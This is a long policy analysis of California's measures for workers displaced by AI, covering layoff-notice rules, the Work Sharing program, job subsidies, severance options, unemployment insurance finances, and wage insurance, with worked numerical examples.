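Cal-WARN's penalties may not apply to a notice that arrives on time but doesn't mention AI, so employers can leave it out with little risk. A modest fine for that omission would improve the data more than a larger fine for missing notices.

The employers' coalition argued that new duties would lead to more lawsuits. It cited a study that found California businesses paid about $824 million in settlements in 2022–23 in cases where layoff notices overlapped with claims under the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for labor law penalties on the state's behalf. The overlap doesn't show that notices cause lawsuits, because layoffs produce both notices and former employees with reasons to sue.

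Its complaint about vague categories was better. Employers could call the same product "generative AI", "productivity automation" or its brand name, and EDD would struggle to add up the answers. EDD could solve most of this by publishing a short list of technology types for employers to choose from.

The spring drafts also called for a public database of individual notices. Under the final law, EDD must include a summary of the technology displacement notices in its regular Cal-WARN reporting and publish a statewide summary every quarter. The quarterly summary will be too slow to serve as a warning. If an employer files a notice on July 1 for layoffs on August 30, the summary for July to September can't be complete until October. Officials who want to act in time will have to use the regular reports or the copies that local workforce boards receive directly.

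It is unclear whether the regular summaries will name employers. If they do, unions and journalists could compare a company's notice with what it told its shareholders, but employers might leave AI out of their notices to avoid that comparison. Naming them is probably still worth it, because New York's experience suggests that employers volunteer very little anyway.

EDD's estimated costs fell sharply as the bill was narrowed. In May, the department estimated $1.8 million to set up the system and at least $400,000 a year to run it. By August, it estimated about $10,000 for setup and $100,000 a year to run it. The August figures still included the hiring notice, so the final law should cost the state less. Legislators added no money for the work, so EDD will have to fund it from its existing budget or ask for more.

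### Other states and Congress

Connecticut also requires employers to say in their layoff notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. Governor Ned Lamont signed the law, Public Act 26-15, in June 2026, and Giella reports that it took effect in October. It is too early to know whether Connecticut employers will answer more openly than those in New York.

New York's legislature has passed a broader measure that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to file annual reports on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Supporters were still urging Hochul to sign it in late August, as the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) shows.

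An annual report would come too late to help people facing a particular layoff, but it could solve two problems that defeated California's hiring notice. Nobody would have to decide which day a hiring freeze became permanent. And because every employer above the threshold would have to file, a company that reported some effect from AI would attract less attention than if it were the only one to tick a box.

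US Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would compile them into a public report. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026. A national rule would let researchers compare states, but it would still depend on employers being willing to name AI as a cause.

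### Does notice help the people who receive it?

The Senate labor committee wrote that advance notice "has proved effective" in giving workers time to adjust, though it cited no study. Notice obviously gives workers time, but the committee did not show whether they then spend less time unemployed.

Advance notice should reduce time out of work because people can start searching before their jobs end. Suppose finding a new job takes someone 20 weeks. With 60 days' notice and a search that starts immediately, that person would be out of work for about 11 weeks instead of 20. In practice the benefit would usually be smaller, because people have less time to search while they are still working and some wait until the job ends. It would be smaller still for someone whose whole occupation is shrinking, since starting earlier doesn't create more vacancies.

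California could estimate how notice affects laid-off workers by comparing people who lost their jobs in layoffs just above and just below Cal-WARN's threshold of 50 workers. Comparing everyone who received notice with everyone who didn't would be misleading, because large employers are more likely to owe notice and their workers differ in pay and experience. EDD has the notices, unemployment claims and wage records, and the California Policy Lab has already linked notices to claims at six companies. Researchers would have to watch for employers that lay off only 49 people to avoid giving notice.

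## Paying employers to keep or hire workers

After an employer gives notice of layoffs, the state has two months to offer it an alternative. In the order, Newsom named Work Sharing, temporary subsidized jobs, and help for small businesses that adopt AI while keeping their staff. He did not mention a subsidy for companies that choose not to automate, although several news outlets reported that he had.

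Paragraph 3(b) required the Labor Agency to send the governor, by November 17, a workplan for expanding enrollment in Work Sharing. The agency does not appear to have published the workplan as of early December 2026.

Paragraph 3(a) required the agency to review "temporary subsidized employment programs like CalWORKs/JobsNOW". CalWORKs gives cash aid and job services to low-income families with children, and counties can use it to cover part of a participant's wages. JobsNOW is a San Francisco program that reimburses employers for part of the wages of people they hire through it. Both mainly serve people with very low incomes. A laid-off programmer with savings and no children wouldn't qualify for CalWORKs, so subsidized jobs would need different eligibility rules and new funding to help many office workers.

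The order's help for small businesses is mostly advice. Paragraph 11 directs GO-Biz to run "educational and other initiatives" on adopting AI while "supporting workforce training and retention". The order sets no conditions on this help, so a bakery could use the advice to replace its bookkeeper. In a press release, the Governor promised small businesses "incentive opportunities", but paragraph 11 doesn't mention incentives.

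### The subsidy that isn't in the order

The New York Times' *California's Governor Signs A.I. Order Aimed at Protecting Workers* (2026) reported that agencies had to study subsidies for companies that keep employees instead of replacing them with AI. SiliconANGLE made the same claim in its headline, *California to explore possible subsidies for companies that don't replace workers* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Times, listed the subsidies among the "specifics" of the new strategy without saying that agencies would only study them.

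The closest phrase in the order is "temporary subsidized employment", which normally means paying part of the wages of someone who was out of work. Jefferson Public Radio's *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, uses "subsidized employment" in the article but the broader term "job subsidies" in the summary above it.

Newsom's speeches probably encouraged the broader reading. Two days before the signing, he told a Washington audience that Democrats should pursue ideas such as universal basic capital or "wage replacement", according to White (2026), in *‘The whole system has to be reimagined’*. He also complained that week about a payroll tax system that "taxes jobs and then subsidizes automation". His office told the Times that agencies could consider tax policy when developing their proposals. Agencies could therefore still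 recommend a subsidy for keeping workers, but none has to study one.

### How Work Sharing works

California started Work Sharing in 1978, the first program of its kind in the country. Officials feared that Proposition 13, that year's property tax limit, would force mass layoffs of public employees. Those layoffs did not happen, and private companies used the program instead.

EDD's *Guide for Work Sharing Employers* (2026) and the Unemployment Insurance Code, as amended in 2020 and reproduced in LegiScan's *California 2019 AB1731 Chaptered*, set out the procedure:

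1. The employer applies online or by mail. It names the employees whose hours it will cut, gives the size of the cut, and estimates how many people it would otherwise lay off. The plan must cover at least two employees and at least 10% of the workforce or of a unit within it.
2. Any union that represents those employees signs the application. Without its signature, they can't take part.
3. EDD approves or rejects the plan within 10 working days. An approved plan starts on a Sunday and lasts up to a year, and the employer can apply for another.
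4. The employer cuts each participant's hours and wages by 10% to 60%. It must keep their health and retirement benefits as they were, unless it makes the same reduction for staff outside the plan.
5. Each week, the employer completes a certification for every participant, and EDD pays the same percentage of the person's weekly unemployment benefit as the percentage cut in hours.

Participants don't have to look for another job, but they must accept any work the employer offers. They can use the free hours for training that EDD approves. The first eligible week is normally unpaid, as with ordinary unemployment benefits, and EDD reduces benefits by one dollar for each dollar of wages from a second job. Temporary, seasonal and leased workers can't take part.

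The employer pays for the benefits indirectly. EDD charges them to the accounts of the companies that employed the person during the period used to calculate the benefit, and higher charges can raise a company's unemployment tax rate in later years, just as they can after layoffs. Employers that reimburse EDD directly instead of paying the tax receive a bill for the full amount.

### Example: 20 people on four days, or four layoffs

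Suppose an insurance office has 20 employees who each earn $1,000 a week, and it needs 20% fewer hours of work. Any employee laid off would qualify for California's maximum weekly benefit of $450. EDD's *Work Sharing Program Toolkit* (2023) gives an example with the same pay, in which a worker whose hours are cut by 20% receives $800 in wages and $90 in benefits.

| Each week | Everyone works four days | Four people lose their jobs |
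|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 20 × $800 = $16,000 | 16 × $1,000 = $16,000 |
| Total unemployment benefits | 20 × $90 = $1,800 | 4 × $450 = $1,800 |
| Income of each affected person | $890 | $450 |
| Loss of income | 11% for 20 people | 55% for four people |

The weekly totals are identical. Work Sharing spreads the loss, so 16 people who would have kept their full pay each give up $110 a week, and four people who would have lost their jobs are each $440 a week better off. Union consent matters partly because senior employees who expect to survive a layoff would be voting to cut their own pay.

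Over a year, Work Sharing would cost more in benefits than layoffs. The four laid-off employees could draw at most 26 weeks of benefits, or $46,800 in total, while a year of Work Sharing, after one unpaid week, would cost $91,800. The office would also have to keep paying for health insurance for 20 people instead of 16, but it would avoid the cost of recruiting and training replacements if business recovered.

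If the office cut everyone to four days without a Work Sharing plan, the workers would receive no benefits. Under the ordinary rules for partial unemployment, EDD ignores a quarter of a person's earnings and subtracts the rest from the weekly benefit. Three-quarters of $800 in earnings is $600, which is more than the $450 benefit.

Work Sharing replaces a smaller share of lost pay for highly paid workers because of the $450 cap. A software developer who earns $3,000 a week would lose $600 in a 20% cut and receive $90. Someone earning $700 would lose $140 and receive $70. Many workers with high AI exposure scores earn closer to what the developer does, so the program would not cover most of their loss.

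### Why few employers use it

From March to November 2020, 8,924 employers applied for Work Sharing and EDD approved 8,056, according to CalMatters. Those numbers are small for a period in which millions of Californians lost their jobs. EDD's *Employers Can Now Manage Work Sharing Program Appeals Online* (2026) reported that more than 6,000 employers were using the department's Work Sharing portal in July 2026. It did not report how many of them had active plans or how many workers were on reduced hours, which would be more useful.

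Cost can't be the main obstacle, because most employers didn't apply even in 2020, when the federal government paid for the benefits in full and, until the end of July, added $600 a week to them. With the supplement, an employee in the insurance office would have taken home $1,490 for a four-day week, almost 50% more than for a full week.

Rodriguez, Segal and von Wachter (2022), in *Short-Time Compensation in the U.S. and California from 2000 to 2022*, point to low awareness, paperwork, outdated technology and weak incentives as reasons few employers use work-sharing. During the pandemic, employers could also use a better-known federal loan program, or lay people off and recall them later. Yet in some states, more than 40% of people claiming unemployment benefits in a given month were on a work-sharing program, so low use isn't inevitable.

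California has already removed some of the paperwork for work sharing. A 2020 law sped up approval, which could previously take months, according to CalChamber's *Streamlining of Work Share Program a Win-Win for Business and Workers* (2020). Employers can now apply, renew and appeal online, but they must still complete a certification for each participant every week.

State law already lets EDD work with GO-Biz on outreach to employers (Public.Law, *Unemployment Insurance Code section 1279.6*), so the order added a deadline rather than a new power. EDD also has two cheap ways to reach employers. It could enclose a page on Work Sharing with the unemployment tax rate notice it mails them every February. It could also contact every employer that files a Cal-WARN notice, although many of them will already have decided on layoffs, and smaller layoffs don't require a notice.

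### Paying for jobs that would have existed anyway

Enrolling more workers is a poor goal if they would have kept their jobs anyway. Economists use the term *deadweight* for spending on jobs that would have existed without the subsidy.

Suppose a company employs 100 customer service representatives and plans to replace 10 of them with a chatbot. The state offers $100 a week for every representative the company keeps. If the offer saves all 10 jobs, the state spends $10,000 a week, or $1,000 for each job saved, which is as much as a representative might earn in a week. 90% of the money pays for jobs the company would have kept anyway. If the offer saves only five jobs, the state pays for 95 people, or $9,500 a week, and each job saved costs $1,900.

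The state doesn't know which 10 jobs are at risk, so it can't reliably pay for only those. The company does know, and would benefit from overstating the number. A subsidy for forgoing automation would make this problem worse, since any company could produce a price quote for a chatbot it never meant to buy. The state would have no layoff or new software to inspect when judging whether the company had really planned to automate.

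Work Sharing has some protection against subsidizing jobs that would have been kept anyway, because the employer has to cut hours. A company with enough work for everyone would lose a day's output each week to get its staff the benefits. But EDD relies on the employer's own estimate of the layoffs it avoided. A restaurant that would have shortened everyone's shifts anyway can join without the program saving any jobs, though its staff would still get useful income support.

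A subsidy for a new hire is easier to check. The agency can confirm that the person was unemployed and now has a job, but it still can't tell whether the employer would have hired someone anyway. Suppose the state pays half of a $1,000 weekly wage for 26 weeks, or $13,000 per hire, and subsidizes 100 hires. If 70 of them would have happened without the subsidy, the state has spent $1.3 million on 30 extra jobs, about $43,000 each. If employers also let 10 other people go to make room, which economists call *displacement*, the net gain is 20 jobs at $65,000 each.

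Displacement matters less if the state mainly wants to change who gets hired. An employer that hires someone who has been out of work for a year instead of someone who left a job last week adds no jobs, but may prevent a much longer spell of unemployment.

The two subsidies also help different people. Paying a company to keep an experienced claims processor preserves what that person knows about its customers and systems, but doesn't help a graduate who can't get a first job. The payroll research suggests that people in their early twenties have fared worst in occupations exposed to AI. A hiring subsidy for beginners in those occupations would at least be directed at that group.

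The Paycheck Protection Program, the federal loan program that competed with Work Sharing in 2020, shows how large deadweight can get. The government lent about $800 billion to small businesses and forgave the loans of those that kept up employment and wages. Research that Rodriguez and colleagues cite found that only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, partly because officials had little time to work out which businesses needed help. California would have more time to design a program for AI, but it would be harder to tell which companies needed help.

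### The evidence on short-time work and hiring subsidies

Outside the United States, programs like Work Sharing are usually called *short-time work*. At the peak of the pandemic, these programs and other wage subsidies supported a third of workers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to *The Structure and Incentives of a COVID related Emergency Wage Subsidy* (2021).

Struggling companies are the ones that apply for short-time work, so simply comparing them with other companies is misleading. The best studies account for this, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe two of them. In France, Cahuc and colleagues (2018) used differences between areas in how quickly officials approved applications and how well employers knew the program. They found that short-time work saved jobs and kept companies in business, particularly those with the largest falls in demand. In Switzerland,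 Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021) compared companies whose applications succeeded with similar companies whose applications failed, and found that the successful applicants had fewer layoffs and were more likely to survive.

Germany's program, *Kurzarbeit*, is the best known. It generally replaces 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents, so it is more generous to well-paid workers than California's. Tilly and Niedermeyer (2016) followed participants in the Nuremberg area and found no lasting loss of earnings, whereas laid-off workers usually earn less for years. But these participants tended to have long careers and many years with their employer, so they might have done well without the program.

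The California evidence has the same weakness. Rodriguez and colleagues used state records to follow claimants through three downturns. People on Work Sharing mostly stayed with their employers and had only small, temporary drops in earnings, while people on full unemployment benefits lost far more at first and changed jobs and industries more often. Companies that value their staff are more likely to apply for Work Sharing, and the researchers warn against reading the differences as effects of the program. In the downturn after the 2008 financial crisis, both groups' total earnings were down by similar amounts two years later. Some of that drop may come from people moving out of California, since the records don't show earnings elsewhere.

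*Macroeconomic Effects of Active Labour Market Policies* (2022), a study of Germany, found that hiring subsidies slightly reduced unemployment in the short term. The researchers attribute this mostly to people moving into the subsidized jobs. They couldn't rule out displacement but concluded that the gains outweighed it. Training did worse in the same study and did not raise the overall employment rate.

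American trials of subsidized jobs have mostly enrolled welfare recipients, people leaving prison and others who struggle to find work. Employment typically rises while the subsidy lasts, but much of the gain fades after it ends. A laid-off analyst with 15 years of experience has different problems, so these trials are a weak guide to how well a version of JobsNOW would work for office workers.

### When the work isn't coming back

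Work Sharing makes most sense when a fall in demand is temporary. In the usual argument for it, which Rodriguez and colleagues set out, the workers are also worth more to their current employer than to another one, and the employer can't borrow enough to keep them until business recovers. But AI can permanently reduce an employer's need for workers. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced job cuts, told Giella that companies were tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done".

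EDD's material conflicts on whether employers can use Work Sharing in this situation. The guide allows it for employers that "must reduce their work force permanently", and the Unemployment Insurance Code covers plans that replace "temporary or permanent layoffs, or both". But EDD's program page describes Work Sharing as a "temporary alternative to layoffs" for businesses whose production or services have fallen, and states that it "cannot be used as a transition to a layoff". A company that handles as many insurance claims as before with fewer hours of human work may not fit that description, because its services haven't fallen.

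The rules are compatible if an employer can use the program to avoid permanent layoffs but not to postpone them. The Code doesn't require a fall in sales, so the insurance office should qualify even if AI caused its surplus of hours. EDD should state on the program page that AI-related cuts can qualify, because an employer reading it now could reasonably conclude that they don't.

Suppose AI has permanently taken over a fifth of the office's work, and three of the 20 employees leave for other reasons during the year. The office now has 17 people for 16 full-time jobs. If they shared the work equally, each person's hours would be cut by about 6%, below the 10% minimum, so Work Sharing payments would stop. The office would now need only this small cut instead of four layoffs. But it would also have left three jobs unfilled, which hurts the young people who might have applied for them.

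The plan works less well if AI takes over another fifth of the work the following year. The office could renew the plan, but it would be using unemployment benefits to keep people in a shrinking occupation. Employees who later lost their jobs could also have fewer unemployment benefits left. Someone who drew $90 a week for 25 weeks and was then laid off within the same benefit year would already have used $2,250, or five weeks of full benefits.

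The most relevant foreign evidence comes from Italy, where companies could use short-time work during mergers, bankruptcies and reorganizations as well as temporary slumps. Giupponi and Landais (2022) found that participants still earned less several years later, though they did better than comparable workers who had lost their jobs. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the lasting troubles of some of those companies could explain why Italy's results were worse than Germany's. This is a reason to expect Work Sharing to help less when AI has replaced a task than when demand has temporarily fallen.

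Work Sharing could still help when an employee's task disappears, because the employee may be worth keeping in another role at the same company. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research that traced more than half of the long-term earnings losses of workers displaced after 2008 to the loss of a good match between worker and employer. The program could pay for the time between roles if the employee spent the fifth day learning the new one, and EDD can already approve such training. Without a new role to move into, the employee would probably be better off starting to look for another job while still on four days' pay.

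## Severance and income support after a layoff

If neither Work Sharing nor a subsidy saves a job, the laid-off worker has to live on savings, unemployment benefits and any severance the employer offers. No general law requires private employers in California to pay severance. Paragraph 3(a) of the order required the Labor Agency to review this safety net by November 17. The agency does not appear to have published the review by early December 2026, so its recommendations and the countries it compared are unknown.

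Employment lawyers interpret the assignment differently. Rosenquist, MacDonald and colleagues list "required severance" among the order's concerns in *California Executive Order Focuses on Worker Protections for Disruption Caused by AI*. But the order calls only for a review of "policies and practices", which could lead to a voluntary guide for employers. Fisher Phillips stays closer to the text in *California Governor Aims to Soften AI’s Impact on Workers*, which warns employers that legislators could act in 2027 if the agency recommends minimum severance.

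### Thirty weeks out of work

Suppose an insurance company lays off a group of employees, including a 45-year-old claims analyst who has worked there for eight years. She earns $78,000 a year, or $1,500 a week, and starts a new job 30 weeks later.

California's Labor Code entitles her to receive all her earned wages, including unused vacation, on her last day. Ten days of vacation would be worth $3,000. An employer that willfully pays late owes a day's wages for each day of delay, up to 30 days. This money isn't severance, and the company can't make her give up legal claims to get it.

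Employers usually offer severance on the condition that the worker agrees not to sue. Suppose a company offers a worker over 40 a week's pay for each year of service, $12,000 in total, on that condition. Because she is part of a group layoff, her waiver of federal age discrimination claims is valid only if she has 45 days to consider the offer.

Unemployment insurance is meant to replace half of a worker's wages, which would be $750 a week for the analyst, but the $450 cap reduces her share to 30%. Because of the cap, about half of the state's workers get less than half of their wages, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2024), the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. EDD tells applicants to expect at least three weeks before the first payment. CBS News' *California EDD faces surge in claims as residents struggle to get benefits* reported that some people were having trouble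 getting help from the department. After one unpaid week, the analyst receives 26 weekly payments, or $11,700, and nothing for the last three weeks.

Her health insurance also becomes more expensive. Under COBRA, a federal law, she can usually stay on the company's plan for at least 18 months, but she may have to pay the whole premium plus a 2% fee. If the plan costs $850 a month and she used to pay $150 of it, her bill rises to $867, which is 44% of her monthly unemployment benefits. She might find a cheaper plan on Covered California, the state's insurance marketplace.

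| Over 30 weeks | No severance | Eight weeks' severance |
|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Extra cost of health insurance | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Unemployment benefits | $11,700 | $11,700 |
| Severance | $0 | $12,000 |
| Net loss before tax | $38,300 | $26,300 |

If she had been too ill to work, California would have paid her about $1,127 a week, two and a half times the unemployment benefit, according to EDD's *Disability Insurance Benefit Payment Amounts*. Workers fund disability insurance through a tax of a little over 1% on all their wages, while employers fund unemployment insurance through a tax on a small part of those wages. Most of the difference in benefits comes from this difference in funding.

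### Why the form of the payment matters

Severance doesn't reduce unemployment benefits. EDD's *Total and Partial Unemployment TPU 460.35* bases this rule on *Powell and Byrd*, a 1965 California Supreme Court decision. The analyst can receive $12,000 from the company and still draw benefits starting in the second week.

She would do worse if the company kept her on the payroll for eight weeks with no work to do. EDD's *Total and Partial Unemployment TPU 460.39* treats such payments as wages, so her unemployment benefits would start eight weeks later. By the time she found a job, she would have received 21 weekly benefit payments instead of 26, a loss of $2,250. The company might cover her health insurance for those eight weeks, which would offset about $1,300 of the loss.

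Pay in place of notice also counts as wages. But EDD's *Total and Partial Unemployment TPU 460.37* treats a payment as pay in place of notice only if a union contract, a written plan or a clearly established policy entitles employees to advance notice or pay instead. An employer can't turn ordinary severance into pay in place of notice by renaming it.

### A fund with one day's money

California's unemployment fund owed the federal government $21.43 billion on January 1, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026*. The fund held about $20 million, enough for roughly one day of benefits.

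The debt dates from 2020, when pandemic claims used up a $3 billion reserve and the state had to borrow. The widespread fraud of that period hit temporary federal programs and didn't add to this loan. Of the 22 states that borrowed during the pandemic, California is the only one that still owes money, according to *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026) by CalTax, a taxpayer group.

California's unemployment insurance fund loses money even when the economy is growing. CalMatters' *California’s unemployment insurance morass will become the next governor’s problem* (2026), an opinion column by Dan Walters, cites EDD's forecast that the fund will collect $4.9 billion in payroll taxes and pay $7.1 billion in benefits in 2026.

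The main cause is that employers pay the tax on only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, the minimum that federal law allows. At the average rate of 3.5%, an employer pays about $250 a year for the analyst and the same for a part-time cashier who earns $14,000. The state has been on its highest schedule of tax rates since 2004, so the rates can't rise automatically to close the gap.

Employers are slowly repaying the loan through a federal surcharge. The federal unemployment tax is normally $42 per worker, but it rises by $21 for each year the loan remains unpaid and reached $126 for 2025. For 2026 it would be $147, or $413 if the federal government also imposes a penalty that it waived the year before. Malara's *Is There Another UI Cost Reduction Waiver in California's Future?* gives the same $126 and $413 figures but dates each a year later than the Department of Labor does.

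Raising all benefits by 10% would cost about $710 million a year and widen the fund's annual shortfall from $2.2 billion to $2.9 billion. The state would have to borrow the difference. The Legislative Analyst's Office reports that concern about the fund has blocked benefit increases, as well as proposals to cover strikers, undocumented workers and independent contractors. The $450 maximum benefit has not changed since 2005. If it had kept up with prices, it would now be roughly $750.

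The state can't easily rescue the unemployment fund with money from the General Fund, its main budget. The General Fund already pays the interest on the loan, $628 million for the 2025 federal fiscal year. *The 2027-28 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) forecasts a $2 billion state deficit at the end of 2027–28 and considerably larger ones after that. If the AI stock boom ends in a crash, annual deficits would exceed $30 billion. Technology companies would probably lay people off at the same time, so unemployment claims would rise just as the state became unable to pay more.

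In 2024, the office proposed taxing the first $46,800 of wages, the pay at which a worker reaches the $450 benefit. At its suggested rate of 1.9%, an employer would pay $889 a year for the analyst instead of about $250. By the same logic, a $750 cap would require a tax base of $78,000. NELP, a workers' rights group, also favors a larger base in *Revitalizing Unemployment Insurance in California* (2024), as does the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, in *Back to the Base ics* (2026).

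The office's plan would also base each employer's tax rate on whether its workforce is growing or shrinking, instead of on the benefits its former workers have drawn. This change would matter more for AI, because a company that used AI to shrink a department without layoffs would pay a higher rate even if none of its former employees had claimed benefits.

Walters describes a stalemate between employers and unions that has lasted since the 2001 benefit increase. In May, the state Senate set aside a Republican amendment to repay at least $5 billion a year from the General Fund. The federal government is another source of uncertainty. *Trump is threatening unemployment funds in California, other states* (Alms, 2026) reported on a June directive aimed at six states with Democratic governors.

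### The choices

The order names severance and stock. Its wording is also broad enough to cover higher or longer unemployment benefits and *wage insurance*, which tops up a worker's pay if their new job pays less than the old one. The table shows what each would be worth to the analyst, assuming her new job pays $1,100 a week.

| Option | Value to the analyst | Who pays | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
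| Mandatory severance of a week's pay per year of service | $12,000 | Her former employer | Employers may hire less or offer lower wages |
| The same amount in stock | $12,000 on paper | The company's shareholders | She carries the risk |
| Benefit cap of $750 | $7,800 more | Employers, through taxes | The fund is already in debt |
| 13 more weeks of benefits | $1,350, for the last three weeks | Employers, through taxes | Some people would search for longer |
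| Wage insurance covering half the drop in pay for two years | $20,800 | Taxpayers or employers, depending on the law | Many people would have taken the job anyway |

Walters mentions talk of a special unemployment benefit for people displaced by AI. EDD would have to decide whether AI caused each claimant's job loss, and claimants and employers would often disagree. A higher benefit for everyone would cost more but would avoid thousands of these disputes.

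### Mandatory severance in other places

Since 2023, New Jersey has required employers with at least 100 employees to pay severance in mass layoffs. Many European countries require it for much smaller layoffs. Here are the basic formulas, applied to the analyst's eight years of service.

| Place | Formula | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California | None | $0 |
| New Jersey | One week's pay per year of service | $12,000 |
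| United Kingdom | One week's pay per year from age 22 to 40 and one and a half weeks from 41, with weekly pay capped at £751 | About $10,000 |
| France | A quarter of a month's pay per year for the first 10 years, then a third | $13,000 |
| Spain | 20 days' pay per year, up to 12 months' pay | About $34,200 |

The British figure assumes an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. In Britain the analyst qualifies for 10 weeks' pay, but a cap limits each week's pay to about two-thirds of her wage. Spain's formula applies to dismissals for economic, technical, organizational or production reasons, so an employer that replaced her with software would owe the same as one that dismissed her because it had lost customers.

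All of these formulas favor people with long service. In Britain, someone needs two years with an employer to qualify. A 23-year-old in her first job would get little or nothing, though the payroll data suggest that her age group has fared worst in occupations exposed to AI.

The best evidence on how severance affects job searches comes from Austria, where employers used to owe two months' salary to workers they dismissed after at least three years on the job. Card, Chetty and Weber compared workers just below and just above that threshold in *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior* (2007). The payment modestly lowered the rate at which people found jobs, by 8% to 12%, and their next jobs were no better paid. The researchers interpret the slower search as a sign that many unemployed people are short of cash and that severance lets them avoid taking a job out of desperation.

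The evidence on hiring is weaker. Lazear's *Job Security Provisions and Employment* (1990) compared 22 countries and estimated that requiring three months' severance after 10 years of service would lower the share of people in work by about one percentage point. Later researchers found that this result depended heavily on the data and methods. Employers can also pass some of the cost of severance on to workers by offering lower starting pay.

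Austria changed its severance system in 2003, and employers now pay 1.53% of each new employee's wages into an account that the worker keeps when changing jobs. For the analyst, that would be about $1,200 a year, or $9,500 after eight years before any investment returns. Employers don't face a large bill when they lay someone off, and employees don't lose the money if they resign. But employers also don't save on severance by avoiding layoffs.

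### What federal benefits law allows

A California severance law would have to avoid conflict with the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, which can include severance programs. The purpose of the override is to let national employers run their plans under one set of rules.

In *Fort Halifax Packing Co. v. Coyne* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a Maine severance law by five votes to four. Maine required companies that closed or moved a large plant to pay employees who had worked there at least three years a week's wages for each year of service. A poultry packing company that had closed its plant argued that ERISA overrode the law. The majority answered that ERISA overrides state laws about benefit plans, but not all state laws about benefits. It reasoned that a single payment, triggered by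 a single event and calculated by a formula, doesn't create a plan because it needs no continuing administration.

A California law that copied Maine's design would probably survive. Monthly payments, continued health insurance or eligibility rules that require judgment would be riskier. In *Bogue v. Ampex Corp.* (1992), the federal appeals court for California and other western states found that a company's severance program was an ERISA plan because the company had to decide in each case whether an executive had received an offer of "substantially equivalent" work. The case concerned a company's own promise, though, rather than a state mandate.

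Limiting severance to people whose jobs AI had replaced would therefore be a poor choice. Someone would have to decide whether AI was a substantial cause of each job loss, which looks much like the judgment in *Bogue*. Employers would also have an incentive of thousands of dollars per worker to leave AI out of their layoff notices. Requiring the same severance in every large layoff would avoid both problems, though it would cost employers more.

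Even a simple formula may not prevent a lawsuit. An association of large employers challenged New Jersey's law under ERISA before it took effect. Austrian-style accounts would be harder to defend because they need continuing administration. California might therefore have to collect the contributions as a tax and run the accounts itself. Higher unemployment benefits wouldn't raise the same issue, because ERISA exempts plans that employers maintain solely to comply with unemployment insurance laws.

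### Severance in stock

An employer can give departing workers new shares or let them keep shares they would otherwise lose by leaving. Block did the latter in February 2026, when it let laid-off employees' stock awards continue to vest until the end of May. It also offered them 20 weeks' salary plus a week for each year of service. On those terms, the analyst would get $42,000 in cash plus the stock.

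Stock makes more sense as an addition to cash severance than as a replacement for it. The argument for stock is that if AI lets a company earn more with fewer people, the workers it laid off should share in the gain. But a laid-off analyst needs to pay rent in the next few months, when the shares may be worth less. If the AI boom ended in a crash, her severance would lose value just as jobs became harder to find.

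Private companies' shares are much riskier because they usually have no public market and the company can restrict sales. If a startup gives the analyst 1,200 shares that it values at $10 each, she may owe income tax on $12,000 that year. At a combined rate of 30%, she would owe $3,600 in cash even though she can't sell the shares.

She could still end up with nothing. Startup investors typically hold preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid before employees with common shares receive anything. If investors are owed the first $120 million and the company sells for $100 million, her 1,200 shares are worthless.

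Stock options can be even less useful to someone without a job. Companies commonly give departing employees 90 days to buy the shares or lose the options. An employee with options on 5,000 shares at $4 each would need $20,000 to buy them while living on $450 a week. A law on stock severance could reduce these risks by letting workers choose cash, giving them years to use their options, and barring companies from counting unsellable shares toward any required minimum.

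### Longer or higher benefits

Longer benefits would mainly help people who are still looking for work after six months. The existing federal-state program adds 13 to 20 weeks only when a state's overall unemployment is high, so it wouldn't help paralegals if their occupation shrank while California was adding jobs in health care.

The usual objection to longer benefits is that people take longer to find work. *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply* (Johnston and Mas, 2018) examines what happened after Missouri suddenly cut the maximum duration of benefits by 16 weeks in 2011. Each month of lost eligibility shortened the time people spent out of work by about a week. By that estimate, 13 extra weeks in California would lengthen the average search by about three weeks. But Missouri's benefits had lasted well over a year before the cut, so extending California's from 26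 weeks to 39 could have a different effect.

A longer search can lead to a better job, but the gain seems small. Nekoei and Weber found in *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?* (2017) that nine extra weeks of benefits in Austria raised wages in the next job by about 0.5%. For the analyst, that would be $5 or $6 a week.

Raising the cap would help her more than adding weeks, because her biggest problem is the drop from $1,500 to $450. The same is true of highly paid office workers generally. But a higher cap wouldn't help a cashier whose benefit is below $450, which is a fair objection to raising it if the state has little money to spend.

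### Topping up pay in a new job

Wage insurance addresses the drop in pay that can continue after a laid-off worker finds a new job. The analyst's new job pays $400 a week less than her old one, or $20,800 a year, and severance and unemployment benefits cover none of the difference.

The federal Trade Adjustment Assistance program offered wage insurance to workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Workers aged 50 or older whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000 a year could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000. The analyst would have met neither requirement, because she is 45 and her new salary is $57,200. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

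In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just below and just above the age limit for wage insurance. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned about a quarter more over the next four years, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The researchers concluded that the program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits.

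California shouldn't count on that last result, because much of the extra tax would go to the federal government while the state would pay for the supplement. Wage insurance for the analyst would cost $20,800 over two years. If it led her to start work eight weeks before her benefits ran out, the unemployment fund would save only $3,600.

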